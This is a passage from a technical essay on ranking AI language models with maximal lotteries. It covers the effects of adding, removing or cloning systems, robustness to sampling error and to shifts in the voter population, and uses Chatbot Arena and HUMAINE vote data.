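We also have to show that the removal creates no new winners. A lottery *q* might be maximal in the smaller game only because it no longer has to face *z*. Suppose *q* loses to *z* by a margin of *d*. Since *z* was not a winner, some maximal lottery *p* of the full game beats it, say by *s*. Now mix the two, with a share $1-t$ of *p* and a small share $t$ of *q*. The mixture's payoff against *z* is

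$$(1-t)\,s - t\,d$$

This is at least zero as long as $t \leq s/(s+d)$. Neither *p* nor *q* loses on average against any other system, so the mixture doesn't either. The mixture is therefore maximal in the full game, and since it includes every member of *q*, all of them were winners before *z* left.

For example, suppose J and K tie, J beats L 75–25, and L beats K 60–40. J and K are both winners, because any mixture of them with up to 5/7 of K is a maximal lottery. L is not a winner, because J beats it. Removing L makes always picking K a maximal lottery too, but the winners are still J and K.

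The evaluator can repeat the argument to remove all the non-winners one by one without changing the winner set. Votes between two non-winners don't affect the set either, because some maximal lottery beats every non-winner regardless of how the non-winners do against each other. In the pooled Arena votes, Khalaf and colleagues found one winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, among 23 models. It would still be the only winner if the results changed in any way for the 231 of 253 pairs that don't include it.

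Removing a winner is different, as the four-system example shows.

| System removed | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|
| None | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |
| A | B 100% |
| B | A 50%, C 30%, D 20% |
| C | A 100% |
| D | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |

D becomes a winner when B leaves, because B was the only system that dominated it. If C's developer withdraws it, A becomes the sole winner even though it gains no votes. An evaluator can publish a table like this beside the winner set. Making the table requires solving one extra game per winner, since the theorem covers the other systems.

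### Testing a newcomer

The same proof gives a quick test for new systems. If a maximal lottery over the existing systems beats the newcomer, the winner set stays the same. That lottery is still maximal in the larger game, and a system that a maximal lottery beats can't be a winner. Since removing a non-winner doesn't change the winner set, adding the newcomer doesn't change it either. If one such lottery beats each of several newcomers, the evaluator can add them all at once.

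If no maximal lottery of the original game beats a new system, that system becomes a winner. If it did not, some maximal lottery of the larger game would beat it. That lottery could not include the new system, so it would also be maximal in the original game, which contradicts the assumption that no such lottery beats the new system.

The test needs only votes between the newcomer and the current winners. In the example, a newcomer joins the winner set if 0.5 times its margin over A, plus 0.2 times its margin over B, plus 0.3 times its margin over C is at least zero. The evaluator can also draw opponents at random from the lottery and check whether the newcomer wins at least half the votes.

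If payoffs are +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and no two systems tie, a newcomer enters the winner set exactly when the systems it beats have more total weight in the old lottery than the systems that beat it. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (Brandt, Seedig and colleagues, 2020) takes this result from a 1997 book by Jean-François Laslier.

### A newcomer that enters

Suppose a new system, X, joins A, B and C. It beats A by 0.40, loses to B by 0.20 and loses to C by 0.10. Its average payoff against the old lottery is

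$$0.5 \times 0.40 - 0.2 \times 0.20 - 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.13$$

so X enters. A beats B, B beats X and X beats A, and the formula for three-way cycles gives these three systems weights of 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9. We still have to check C:

| Opponent | From A (2/9) | From B (4/9) | From X (3/9) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | -0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| B | 0.07 | 0 | -0.07 | 0 |
| X | -0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
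| C | -0.04 | 0.22 | -0.03 | 0.14 |

C drops out of the set, although it beats X 55–45 and still beats A 60–40. It was in the set because it was the only system that beat A, but X now beats A by a wider margin. B, which beats C 75–25, also has more than twice its former weight. D would stay out even if it beat X 100–0, because its losses to A and B would outweigh that win.

Adding a system can also turn a loser into a winner. If A and B are the only systems and A beats B, A is the only winner. If a newcomer then beats A but loses to B, the three form a cycle and B becomes a winner. Retiring a losing model therefore doesn't affect the current winner set, but it can affect later ones. A retired model can't be compared with later releases, so it can't enter the set even if it would beat them.

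### Exact copies

A clone performs the same as an existing system against every opponent. If someone adds a clone of C, a lottery can split C's 30% between the two copies in any way without changing any payoff. A and B keep their weights and both copies of C are winners, while a clone of a non-winner is also a non-winner.

Bradley-Terry scores don't have this property. Take A, B and C with 100 votes on each pair. B wins 110 votes in total, A 105 and C 85, so B ranks first. Now B's developer submits a second copy of B, and the two copies split their votes against each other 50–50. A rises to 170 votes and each copy of B to 160, so A ranks first. A benefits because it beats B and now meets B twice. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that anyone can inflate a system's Elo rating by adding copies of an opponent it beats.

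Clones can also distort predictions when there is no cycle. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. With one copy of B and the same number of games for each pair, the fitted ratings predict that A beats C 78% of the time. With ten copies, the prediction falls to 63%. Each copy adds two close results, one against A and one against C, which pull the ratings of A and C together, while the large gap appears only in the games between A and C. Under the Nash equilibrium, A is the only winner however many copies of B there are.

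The winner set is less sensitive than the weights to copies of a system. If X and Y tie and are the only systems, the most even maximal lottery gives each 50%. If someone then adds a copy of X, the most even lottery gives each of the three systems a third. X and its copy now hold two thirds of the weight between them, but the winners are still X and Y, along with the copy. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a game with a third player, who picks the prompt. Copies of prompts changed the ratings when ordinary entropy was used to select an equilibrium, so the paper introduces a measure of evenness that counts copies as one. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers another clone-invariant method for games with more than two players.

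### Weaker and slightly better variants

Companies rarely submit exact copies. They more often submit an older or smaller version of a model already on the list. Suppose these variants do no better than the original against any opponent. Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding them doesn't change the winners among systems other than the original and its variants, and that the original stays in the set if it was there before. Their proof covers a more general class of lotteries that includes maximal lotteries.

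The proof moves all the probability from the variants to the original. This can't lower the lottery's payoff against any system, because the original does at least as well as each variant against every system. The resulting lottery uses only old systems and is maximal among them. A variant that loses to the original is dominated, so it can't be a winner.

The theorem doesn't cover a variant that is slightly better than the original against even one opponent. Suppose C's developer releases C2, which ties with C and has the same results against the other systems, except that it wins 26% of its votes against B instead of 25%. C2 beats the old lottery by 0.004, so it enters the winner set. The new lottery gives A 49%, B 20% and C2 31%. This lottery beats C by 0.004, so C drops out. The combined weight of C and C2 hardly changes, but C2 replaces C on the list because of a difference of one vote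 in a hundred against B.

In experiments by Liu, Gemp and colleagues, near-copies also affected ratings only gradually. They used 500 prompts and 17 models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, and added copies of prompts on which the top-rated model did badly. With 250 copies, the model fell far down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. With near-copies of the prompts, the equilibrium rankings changed somewhat but did not suddenly collapse. This is only indirect evidence about variants of models, since the experiments copied prompts.

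### Many chances to get lucky

All these theorems concern the margins in the payoff matrix. Two identical models have the same true margins, but voters see different samples of their answers, so their measured margins differ. A company that submits many copies therefore gets many chances at a lucky result.

Suppose A is the true best system and wins 55% of votes against B. Each copy of B gets 101 votes against A, about the average per pair on Arena's list. One copy has a 16% chance of winning a majority of those votes, and with ten copies, the chance that at least one wins a majority is 82%. If that happens, A is no longer a Condorcet winner. Even if A beats every other system, the winner set then includes at least one copy of B that beat A. With 1,001 votes per copy, the chance that at least one of the ten beats A falls below 1%.

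*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives evidence that companies have had such opportunities. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google on Chatbot Arena. The site allowed some companies to test several versions at once and publish only the one they preferred. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which also submits models to the arena, and they ran an experiment with Cohere's models. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. This difference is within the uncertainty of about 20 points on each score, and chance alone can separate identical copies by that much. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

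Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of choosing the best of many variants, but their figures conflict. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in the summary, but about 50 points from 20 in the main text. The simulated variants also differ in true quality, so part of the gain comes from finding a better model, which is a legitimate use of testing.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* isolates the effect of luck by assuming that the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. An extra copy gives the company another chance at a high score and gives every model a new opponent. The second effect can help or hurt, but it shrinks as votes accumulate. The paper proves that in a large enough field with enough votes per pair, a company gains from copying any model that has a real chance of coming first but is not certain to. If ten companies each enter one equally good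 model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters ten copies instead, its chance rises to 10/19, or about 53%.

In simulations that treated Arena's scores of 1 January 2026 as the true ones, one extra copy moved some models up by seven places or more. The gains were larger in categories with 30 or fewer votes per pair.

The winner set is probably more exposed to this problem than a score ranking, because a system can enter the set through one lucky result against the leader. A Bradley-Terry score reduces the noise by averaging a system's results against many opponents.

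The paper proposes that each company rank its own models before scoring. A model's score then can't exceed that of any model its company ranked higher. If a company submits two copies of a model, the one it ranked first keeps its own score, and the second copy doesn't give the company another chance at a higher one. For a winner set, the simplest equivalent would be to let each company name one version in advance and leave its others out of the game. Private testing would then do no harm, provided that the payoff matrix uses only votes cast after the company has made its choice.

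### How small a stable set can be

A shorter list of winners would be more useful, but a rule that makes the list too short loses its protection against irrelevant systems. Brandt, Seedig and colleagues call a rule stable if removing systems it did not choose leaves its choice unchanged, and if, whenever it chooses the same winners from two sets of systems, it also chooses them from the combined set. They study results without ties and consider only which system wins each pair, not the margin.

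The Copeland rule is not stable. In the four-system example, A and B are the winners because they beat the most opponents, two each. Removing D, a losing system, leaves A, B and C with one win each, so C becomes a winner too.

The Smith set, the group of leaders from the cycle test, is stable but contains all four systems in the example. The bipartisan set based on signs is also stable and contains only A, B and C. Brandt and colleagues prove that, for any number of systems, no stable rule chooses fewer on average than the bipartisan set.

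The proof turns all of one system's wins into losses and its losses into wins. A stable rule must choose that system in at least one of the two versions. The bipartisan set chooses it in exactly one, because the reversal swaps the weight of the systems it beats with the weight of those that beat it, so it passes the entry test once and fails it once. If we count every possible pattern of results equally, any stable rule therefore chooses at least half the systems on average, and the bipartisan set chooses exactly half.

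Real votes usually give much smaller sets than this average over all patterns. The result only partly carries over to margins. The margin-based winner set always passes the first condition, by the removal proof above. It also passes the second if its winners have only one maximal lottery among themselves, since that lottery then beats all the losing systems in both fields. It can fail the second condition when some winners tie.

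### Does the choice of field matter too much?

Balduzzi and colleagues argue that including every available system does no harm apart from the extra computation. Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging can depend heavily on which systems are included. They tested it on their Atari data, in a version of the method where one player picks one of the eight programs and the other picks a game for it to play. Four programs tied for first place: A3C, Dist-DQN, Rainbow and Duel. In the equilibrium, the second player picked from only four of the games: Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture.

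They then added the scores of a human player and of a program that moves at random. The human took Duel's place in the four-way tie. The equilibrium again included four games, but Breakout was the only one from the original four. When Lanctot and colleagues treated the games as voters instead, the order of the eight programs hardly changed, and Rainbow beat every other competitor before and after the additions.

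This does not contradict the removal theorem. The human player was a newcomer strong enough to enter the winner set, and such a newcomer can push out an old winner, as X did to C. Rescaling is another possible cause. Atari games have very different scoring scales, so Nash averaging first rescales each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. A new competitor with the lowest or highest score on a game changes the rescaled scores of all the others, while the theorem assumes that the payoffs among existing systems stay fixed. Because the experiment added two competitors at once and rescaled the scores, we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

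Pairwise votes avoid the second problem because A's margin over B doesn't depend on which other systems are included. Evaluators who build payoffs from benchmark scores can also avoid it by fixing each task's scoring scale in advance or counting only which system did better.

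## Checking the winner set against sampling error

The results on adding and removing systems treat the margins as known, but an evaluator has only estimates from a limited number of votes. In the four-system example, the cycle depends on C's 60–40 win over A. Suppose 60% of a large population prefers C to A, and the evaluator collects 25 votes on that pair. A then comes out ahead about 15% of the time, which makes A the only winner if the other results stay the same. With 100 votes, A comes out ahead about 2% of the time.

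The set changes abruptly as the votes on this pair approach a tie:

| Votes, C against A | Winners | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | A, B, C | A 61%, B 2%, C 37% |
| 50–50 | A, C | A at least 62.5%, C the rest |
| 49–51 | A | A 100% |

Two voters who switch from C to A therefore remove two of the three winners.

Sampling error can reverse the majority in the other pairs too. With 25 votes on every pair and different voters for each pair, A is the only winner in about 14% of samples and B in about 6%. The remaining 80% have three winners, since the number of winners is always odd when every pair has an odd number of votes.

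### The guarantee is steadier than the membership

Suppose every estimated margin $\hat M_{ij}$ is within $e$ of the true margin $M_{ij}$, and let $p$ be a maximal lottery for the estimates. Against any opponent *j*,

$$\sum_i p_i M_{ij} \geq \sum_i p_i \hat M_{ij} - e$$

$$\sum_i p_i \hat M_{ij} - e \geq 0 - e = -e$$

The first line holds because an average of errors can't exceed the largest of them, and the second because a maximal lottery never loses on average in the game it was computed from. The lottery therefore loses by at most $e$ on average, so it wins at least $50\% - e/2$ of the votes against any rival.

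In the last row of the table, the estimated margin of C over A is -0.02 and the true margin is 0.20, an error of 0.22. The estimated lottery always picks A and leaves out two true winners, but its worst loss is only 0.20.

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) gives a bound of $2e$ for general games, where errors can affect both a player's current payoff and the payoff from switching. The bound here is $e$ because a lottery's payoff against itself is always zero.

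With $n$ votes on each of $N$ pairs, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a value of $e$ that covers all pairs at once with probability $1-\delta$:

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(2N/\delta)}{n}}$$

For 23 models with 147 votes per pair, like the Arena data that Khalaf and colleagues used, $e$ is 0.35 at 95% confidence. The lottery is then guaranteed only about 32% of the votes. Reducing $e$ to 0.1 would raise the guarantee to 45%, but would require about 1,840 votes per pair, or about 470,000 in total.

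These are worst cases. The real loss is usually smaller because errors in different margins partly cancel. An evaluator can measure the loss by computing the lottery from some of the votes and testing it on the rest. Khalaf and colleagues held back 20% of the Arena votes and found a gap of roughly 6% between the maximal lottery's win rates on the two parts. They also prove an error bound, but it covers uncertainty about the shares of user groups.

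A lottery can be nearly optimal without including all the winners. In the earlier example, F, G and H are all winners, yet always picking F never loses by more than 0.01. The short random lists that Cai and colleagues propose have the same limitation. A 40-entry list drawn from a maximal lottery leaves out a winner with a weight of 1% about two times in three. Good performance against rivals is therefore no evidence that a published list of winners is complete.

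### What to report

An evaluator can see how much the membership depends on chance by resampling the votes:

1. For each pair, draw as many votes as it has, at random and with replacement.
2. Build a new payoff matrix and find all its winners, using Brandt and Fischer's program in case of ties.
3. Repeat this several hundred times and report how often each system is a winner.
4. Report the maximal lottery for the original votes, and the margin by which each excluded system loses to it.

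*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of games estimated from data, describes this kind of resampling, known as the bootstrap. It uses the bootstrap to estimate how much a player could gain by abandoning the estimated equilibrium, and reports that the estimates were often close to the gains in the true game. Khalaf and colleagues drew 200 resamples and published standard errors for the lottery's weights. For a winner set, the share of resamples in which a system is a member is more useful than a standard error, because a system with an average weight of 5% could have 5% in every resample, or 50% in a tenth of them and none in the rest.

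The next table gives approximate results for the four-system example with 100 votes per pair. In one column, each user voted on all six pairs, and the evaluator resamples users. In the other, different people voted on each pair, and the evaluator resamples the votes on each pair separately.

| System | Weight in the lottery | Winner when resampling users | Winner when resampling pairs separately | Loses to the lottery by |
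|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | over 99% | over 99% | 0 |
| B | 20% | 97% | 93% | 0 |
| C | 30% | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| D | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0.20 |

D never wins when the evaluator resamples users, because every user prefers B to D. When different people vote on each pair, chance can make D look better than B against A or C, and D then sometimes replaces B in the winner set. This can happen even if no majority reverses, so checking the majorities in the cycle isn't enough. If the same people judged several pairs, the evaluator should resample users.

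The last column shows how secure an exclusion is. Suppose the estimated lottery beats an excluded system *z* by $s$ according to the estimates. According to the true margins, it beats *z* by at least $s-e$ and loses to any other system by at most $e$. Let $q$ be a true maximal lottery that gives *z* a weight of $q_z$. The estimated lottery's average payoff against $q$ is at least $q_z s - e$, and it can't be positive because nothing beats $q$. Therefore

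$$q_z \leq \frac{e}{s}$$

For D, $s$ is 0.20. If no margin is off by more than 0.05, D's weight in any true maximal lottery is at most 25%, and if no margin is off by more than 0.01, it is at most 5%. The inequality limits D's weight but doesn't prove that D is outside the true winner set. A system that loses to the lottery by only 0.01 could still have a large weight in a true maximal lottery.

Resampling understates the uncertainty in lopsided or thin results, because a 1–0 result is 1–0 in every resample and a pair that never met stays at zero. One remedy is to draw each pair's win rate from a distribution that adds one imaginary vote for each side to the real votes. After a 1–0 result, this gives the loser a 25% chance of being the true majority choice.

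A system's frequency is also not the probability that it truly belongs in the set. If A and C are exactly tied in the population, the sampled votes will favor one of them by chance, and the resamples will tend to favor the same one. A frequency near 50% is a clear sign that the votes don't settle whether the system belongs, but a tie can also produce a frequency of 90%.

### How many votes the winner set needs

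The number of votes needed to confirm a three-way cycle depends mostly on its closest majority. A 60–40 split needs about 100 votes, but a 51–49 split needs about 9,600. A single winner is easier to confirm because only the pairs that include it matter. *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) studies how to find an equilibrium in which each player always picks one move. In the margin game, this means a Condorcet winner. The paper's method matches the known minimum number of samples, up to logarithmic factors, and that minimum depends only on the payoffs in the equilibrium's row and column. Once there is a likely winner, the evaluator should therefore collect most new votes on pairs that include it.

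Finding a larger set also requires showing that the other systems don't belong to it. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, prove that in certain games with three moves for one player and two for the other, any method that reliably finds a nearly exact solution needs at least about $1/\Delta^2$ samples, where $\Delta$ is a rescaled version of the margin by which the excluded move loses at equilibrium. The proof uses three games whose payoffs differ by small multiples of $\Delta$ but whose equilibria have different supports. A method with too few samples can't reliably tell these games apart. Halving the margin therefore roughly quadruples the minimum number of votes needed.

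The method keeps sampling until the estimated gap is at least four times the error. If the gap is too small for the accuracy the user asked for, it returns an approximate equilibrium instead of identifying the support. This also suits evaluation, since a lottery can perform well before it is certain which systems belong in it. The exact bounds don't apply to a margin game with three or more systems, where both players have at least three moves.

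*On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (2023), by the same three researchers, covers larger games. Their test accepts an estimated support only if its members have a reliable, unique equilibrium among themselves and every excluded move loses by more than the payoff error times a constant that depends on the support's size. Their overall performance bound grows exponentially with this size in the worst case, but they saw no such growth in losses when they ran experiments with supports of up to 100 moves.

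Exact ties are harder, because no finite number of votes is enough to distinguish a gap of zero from a very small one. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, gives a method for games with several equilibria. It takes all the lotteries that are nearly optimal for the estimates, picks a central one, and keeps the moves whose weight in that lottery exceeds a threshold. When the error is small, the threshold is the square root of the error, so it shrinks more slowly than the error. Zhang shows that sufficiently accurate estimates then recover every move that at least one optimal strategy uses, which for margins is the full winner set. But the accuracy required depends on the true game, so an evaluator can't tell from this result alone when to stop collecting votes.

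### Regularised games

Another response to sampling error is to change the game so that small errors have only small effects. NashEval, the method in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, makes each player pay a penalty that depends on their lottery. The penalty is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward at least as fast as a quadratic. One choice is

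$$\Omega(p) = \frac{L}{2} \sum_i p_i^2$$

where $L$ is the strength of the penalty. A lottery that always picks one system pays $L/2$, and an even mixture of $n$ systems pays $L/(2n)$. The equilibrium is now unique. If $p$ and $p'$ are the equilibria for two payoff matrices $M$ and $M'$, the paper's bound becomes

$$\lVert p - p' \rVert \leq \frac{1}{L}\, \lVert (M - M')\,p' \rVert$$

with distances measured as ordinary lengths of vectors. The weights therefore move by at most the payoff error divided by $L$. Without a penalty there is no such limit, since a tiny change can move all the weight between two nearly tied systems.

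The bound only helps if the penalty is large compared with the errors. With an error of 0.2 and an $L$ of 0.1, the bound is 2, which rules nothing out because two lotteries can never be more than about 1.41 apart. A penalty large enough to make the bound useful can also change who wins.

#### What the penalty costs

Suppose X beats Y by a margin of $d$, and both players start by always picking X. If one player moves a small probability $t$ to Y, they lose $dt$ in payoff but save about $Lt$ in penalty. The move pays whenever $d$ is less than $L$, so a loser enters the support whenever its losing margin is below $L$. Solving for the equilibrium gives Y's weight as

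$$p_Y = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d}{L}\right) \quad \text{for } 0 \leq d \leq L$$

With an $L$ of 0.1, a system that loses to X 52.5–47.5 gets a weight of 25%. The mixture is only slightly worse than always picking X, since X beats it by 0.0125. But the list of winners now has two systems, while the ordinary method gives only one.

The same argument applies to any number of systems. A Condorcet winner remains the only winner if it beats every rival by at least $L$, and otherwise at least one other system joins it. The penalised set is therefore no longer Condorcet consistent.

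The paper suggests that a quadratic penalty instead makes the support smaller. This is wrong for two systems, and a strong enough penalty brings every system into the support in any game. But a moderate penalty can remove winners with tiny weights. In the example with F, G and H, an $L$ of 0.1 changes the weights from 98%, 1% and 1% to 55%, 45% and 0%, so H, which loses to G 990–10, drops out. In the four-system example, the winners remain A, B and C for any $L$ up to 1, although their weights shift from 50%, 20% and 30% to 40%, 35% and 25%.

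The paper tested penalties of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on simulated data with five systems and three voters. It scored the overlap between the predicted winners and a reference set, where 1 means the two sets are identical. Neither this score nor exploitability changed much up to a penalty of 0.01, and both became slightly worse beyond that. However, the overlap improved a little between 0.1 and 1, which the paper attributes to a smaller support with fewer false winners.

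That improvement may have a simpler explanation. The paper computes the reference set under the same penalty as the prediction, so a strong penalty can enlarge both. If both sets included all five systems, they would overlap perfectly, but we would learn nothing about the winners of the original game.

The test is also easy for weak penalties. When three voters compare pairs or rank the systems, every true margin is either 1/3 or 1. A Condorcet winner therefore beats each rival by at least 1/3, and no penalty up to 0.1 can add a system to the reference set. The leaders on real leaderboards are often separated by margins of 0.02 or less, so even a penalty of 0.1 could add several systems. An evaluator who uses a penalty should publish its strength and the winner set computed without it, so readers can see which systems won only because of the penalty.

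## Checking the winner set against changes in who votes

Resampling shows how much the winner set depends on which votes an evaluator happened to collect, but not how the set would change if different people voted. Next year's users may speak different languages or want different things, and collecting more votes from current users would not show how those differences affect the winner set.

### Two languages and three models

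Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users compare three models. In both groups, 80% prefer model 1 to model 2 and 80% prefer model 2 to model 3, so both margins are 0.60. The groups disagree only about models 1 and 3. English speakers prefer model 1 by 80–20, while Spanish speakers prefer model 3 by 80–20, so the Spanish speakers' majority preferences form a cycle.

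If a share $\alpha$ of the voters speaks English, the pooled margin of model 3 over model 1 is

$$M_{31} = 0.6\,(1-\alpha) - 0.6\,\alpha = 0.6\,(1-2\alpha)$$

When the English share is below half, this margin is positive and the pooled votes also form a cycle. The formula for three-way cycles then gives models 1 and 3 a weight of $1/(3-2\alpha)$ each and model 2 the rest. At half, models 1 and 3 tie, and above half, model 1 beats both other models.

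| English speakers | Winners | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1, 2, 3 | a third each |
| 40% | 1, 2, 3 | 0.45, 0.09, 0.45 |
| 49% | 1, 2, 3 | 0.495, 0.01, 0.495 |
| 50% | 1, 3 | model 1 at least 0.5, model 3 the rest |
| over 50% | 1 | model 1 only |

When English speakers' share of the votes rises from 49% to 51%, two of the three winners disappear, although no voter's preference between any two models has changed. The switch to a new lottery makes little difference in the pooled votes, since the lottery for 49% would still win at least 49.4% of them at 51%. It makes a much larger difference within each language group. At 49%, the lottery wins about 35% of the votes in each group against the strongest rival in that group. At 51%, the lottery always picks model 1, which no rival beats among English speakers but which wins only 20% of Spanish speakers' votes against model 3.

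### A majority of 51% takes everything

Suppose 51% of users always prefer A to B and 49% always prefer B to A. A is the Condorcet winner, so the winner set is A alone, even though A loses every vote to B among the 49%.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to maximal lotteries for this reason and because the result can flip abruptly. They also prove that a system ranked first by a sizeable minority may get no weight under a maximal lottery or under a rule that picks the system with the most total wins. Following a random voter's first choice would give A 51% and B 49%.

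Halpern and colleagues point out that when there is a cycle, the result at least shows that voters disagree. If two opposed groups don't create a cycle, their disagreement doesn't appear in the result, even when the groups are nearly equal in size.

A score ranking can treat the minority better. In the earlier example, two of the five voters rank the answers X, Y, Z and the other three rank them Z, X, Y. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulated a population with these preferences. Its method based on maximal lotteries gave a probability close to 1 to Z, which two fifths of the voters rank last, while the usual training on scores chose X, which nobody ranks last.

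In the 51–49 example, an even lottery over A and B would help the minority. Against B, the lottery picks A half the time and loses, and picks B the other half and ties, so its win rate among the minority is 25% instead of 0%. Among the majority, the win rate against A falls from 50% to 25%. No lottery can do better than 25% in both groups, because adding weight to one group's favourite takes it from the other's. The even lottery does only slightly worse in the pooled votes, where it still wins 49.5% against A.

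### Robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. Each group *k* has its own payoff matrix $M^{(k)}$ and makes up a share $w_k$ of the population. The payoff matrix for the whole population is the weighted average

$$M(w) = \sum_k w_k M^{(k)}$$

The evaluator starts from the estimated shares $w^0$ and chooses a radius $\rho$ between 0 and 1, which limits how far the shares may move:

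$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |w_k - w^0_k| \leq \rho$$

A radius of 0.1 allows up to 10% of the population to move from some groups to others. A robust lottery is one whose lowest average payoff, over all these mixes and all opponents, is as high as possible:

$$\max_p \; \min_w \; \min_j \; \sum_i p_i M_{ij}(w)$$

At radius 0, the robust lottery is an ordinary maximal lottery. At radius 1, any single group could make up the whole population, so the robust lottery maximises its result in the group where it does worst.

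The next table applies the method to the two-language example, with an estimate of 60% English speakers. The last two columns give the lowest win rate over all allowed mixes and opponents.

| Radius | Possible share of English speakers | Robust lottery | Lowest win rate | Lowest win rate of model 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50–70% | model 1 only | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 40–80% | model 1 91%, model 2 9% | 47% | 44% |
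| 1 | 0–100% | model 1 67%, model 2 33% | 40% | 20% |

Model 2 becomes a winner even though 80% of each group prefers model 1 to it. The lottery includes model 2 because it beats model 3, which beats model 1 among Spanish speakers. The lottery could also combine model 3 with model 1, but English speakers like model 3 less than they like model 2. Being a robust winner therefore doesn't show that any group likes a system best.

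#### Solving for a robust lottery

Write $f_{jk}$ for the lottery's payoff against opponent *j* in group *k*. If the radius is no larger than the smallest group's share, and no larger than the combined share of all groups but the largest, the worst mix moves a share $\rho$ from the group where the lottery does best against *j* to the group where it does worst. The payoff against *j* is then

$$\sum_k w^0_k f_{jk} - \rho\,\big(\max_k f_{jk} - \min_k f_{jk}\big)$$

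The method therefore penalises differences between groups, and the radius sets the size of the penalty. A larger radius can use up a whole group, which makes this formula inexact. Khalaf and colleagues give a linear program that works for any radius:

$$\text{maximise } t \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \leq \mu_j - 2\rho\lambda_j + \sum_k w^0_k \gamma_{jk}$$

$$\mu_j + \gamma_{jk} \leq \sum_i p_i M^{(k)}_{ij}, \qquad -\lambda_j \leq \gamma_{jk} \leq \lambda_j$$

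for every opponent *j* and group *k*, with probabilities that are not negative and add up to 1. Here $t$ is the guaranteed payoff, $\mu_j$ is a baseline payoff against *j*, and $\gamma_{jk}$ is group *k*'s departure from that baseline. The number $\lambda_j$ caps the departures, and a larger cap lowers $t$ more when the radius is larger. With 23 models and four groups the program has 162 unknowns, which is easy for any solver.

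### Which properties carry over

A robust Condorcet winner beats or ties every other system in every allowed mix. Khalaf and colleagues prove that always picking such a system is a robust lottery, and that it is the only robust lottery if the system also beats each rival in at least one allowed mix. In the table, Model 1 meets both conditions at radius 0.1. At radius 1, a robust Condorcet winner must not lose to any rival in any group.

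Robust lotteries also exclude a system if some other system has a higher margin against every opponent in every allowed mix, and they still protect against weaker variants of a model. But the parity check doesn't carry over, because a robust lottery can have an even number of winners without ties or rounding errors, as it does in the 51–49 and two-language examples, which each have two winners.

Population consistency fails too. A lottery can be robust for each of two populations and stop being robust when they merge. A proof by Khalaf and colleagues amounts to the following case, with systems S, T and U and two regions of equal size. Each region has two groups of users, in unknown proportions:

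- In the first region, one group ranks the systems U, T, S and the other ranks them T, U, S.
- In the second region, one group again ranks them U, T, S. The other prefers S to U and splits evenly on the other two pairs.

An even lottery over T and U is robust in each region and guarantees a win rate of 25%. It guarantees the same rate in the merged population, but there a lottery with a third on T and two thirds on U guarantees 33%. The robust lottery shifts towards U because users who rank U, T, S could make up the whole merged population, while each of the other two groups can make up at most half of it. An evaluator with data from two regions should therefore solve one program for both, since a lottery that is robust in each region may not be robust in the merged population.

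### Results by language

Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to the 37,109 Arena votes on 23 models, grouped by prompt language. At radius 0, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only winner, but it is not the sole winner in any of the four languages. Chinese prompts have five winners, English three and Russian seven, while o3 wins alone for Polish.

At radius 1, the robust lottery picks Gemini 2.5 Pro 36% of the time, DeepSeek R1 30%, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick 27% and Opus 4 7%. The table compares this lottery with always picking Gemini. Each win rate is against the strongest rival in that language.

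| Prompt language | Votes | Votes per pair | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | Robust lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26,172 | 103 | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Polish | 4,842 | 19 | 47.8% | 43.9% |
| Russian | 3,530 | 14 | 28.6% | 43.9% |
| Chinese | 2,565 | 10 | 33.3% | 43.9% |

Russian and Chinese prompts, which supply 16% of the votes, gain 15 and 11 percentage points, while English and Polish prompts lose between 3 and 4. Given these margins, no lottery over the 23 models can guarantee more than 43.9% in all four languages.

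Khalaf and colleagues held out a fifth of the votes. On those votes, a larger radius raised the win rate in the worst group and slightly lowered it in the best groups. The gap between the pooled win rates on training and held-out votes fell from about 6% for the ordinary lottery to about 2% at radius 1.

### Results by ethnicity and politics

The HUMAINE data allow a test with groups of people instead of prompts. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*) collected the votes from paid participants in the United States and Britain, whom they recruited by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chatted with two anonymous models at once for at least three turns before voting.

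Khalaf and colleagues kept 15 models from a later release of about 174,000 votes. They grouped the voters by ethnicity, which gave 14,266 votes from White participants, 4,134 from Black, 3,359 from Asian and 1,392 from Mixed participants. As with languages, a larger radius spread the weight over more models and raised the worst group's win rate on held-out votes. They report similar results for political groups and for votes on AI search tools.

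### How strong is the evidence?

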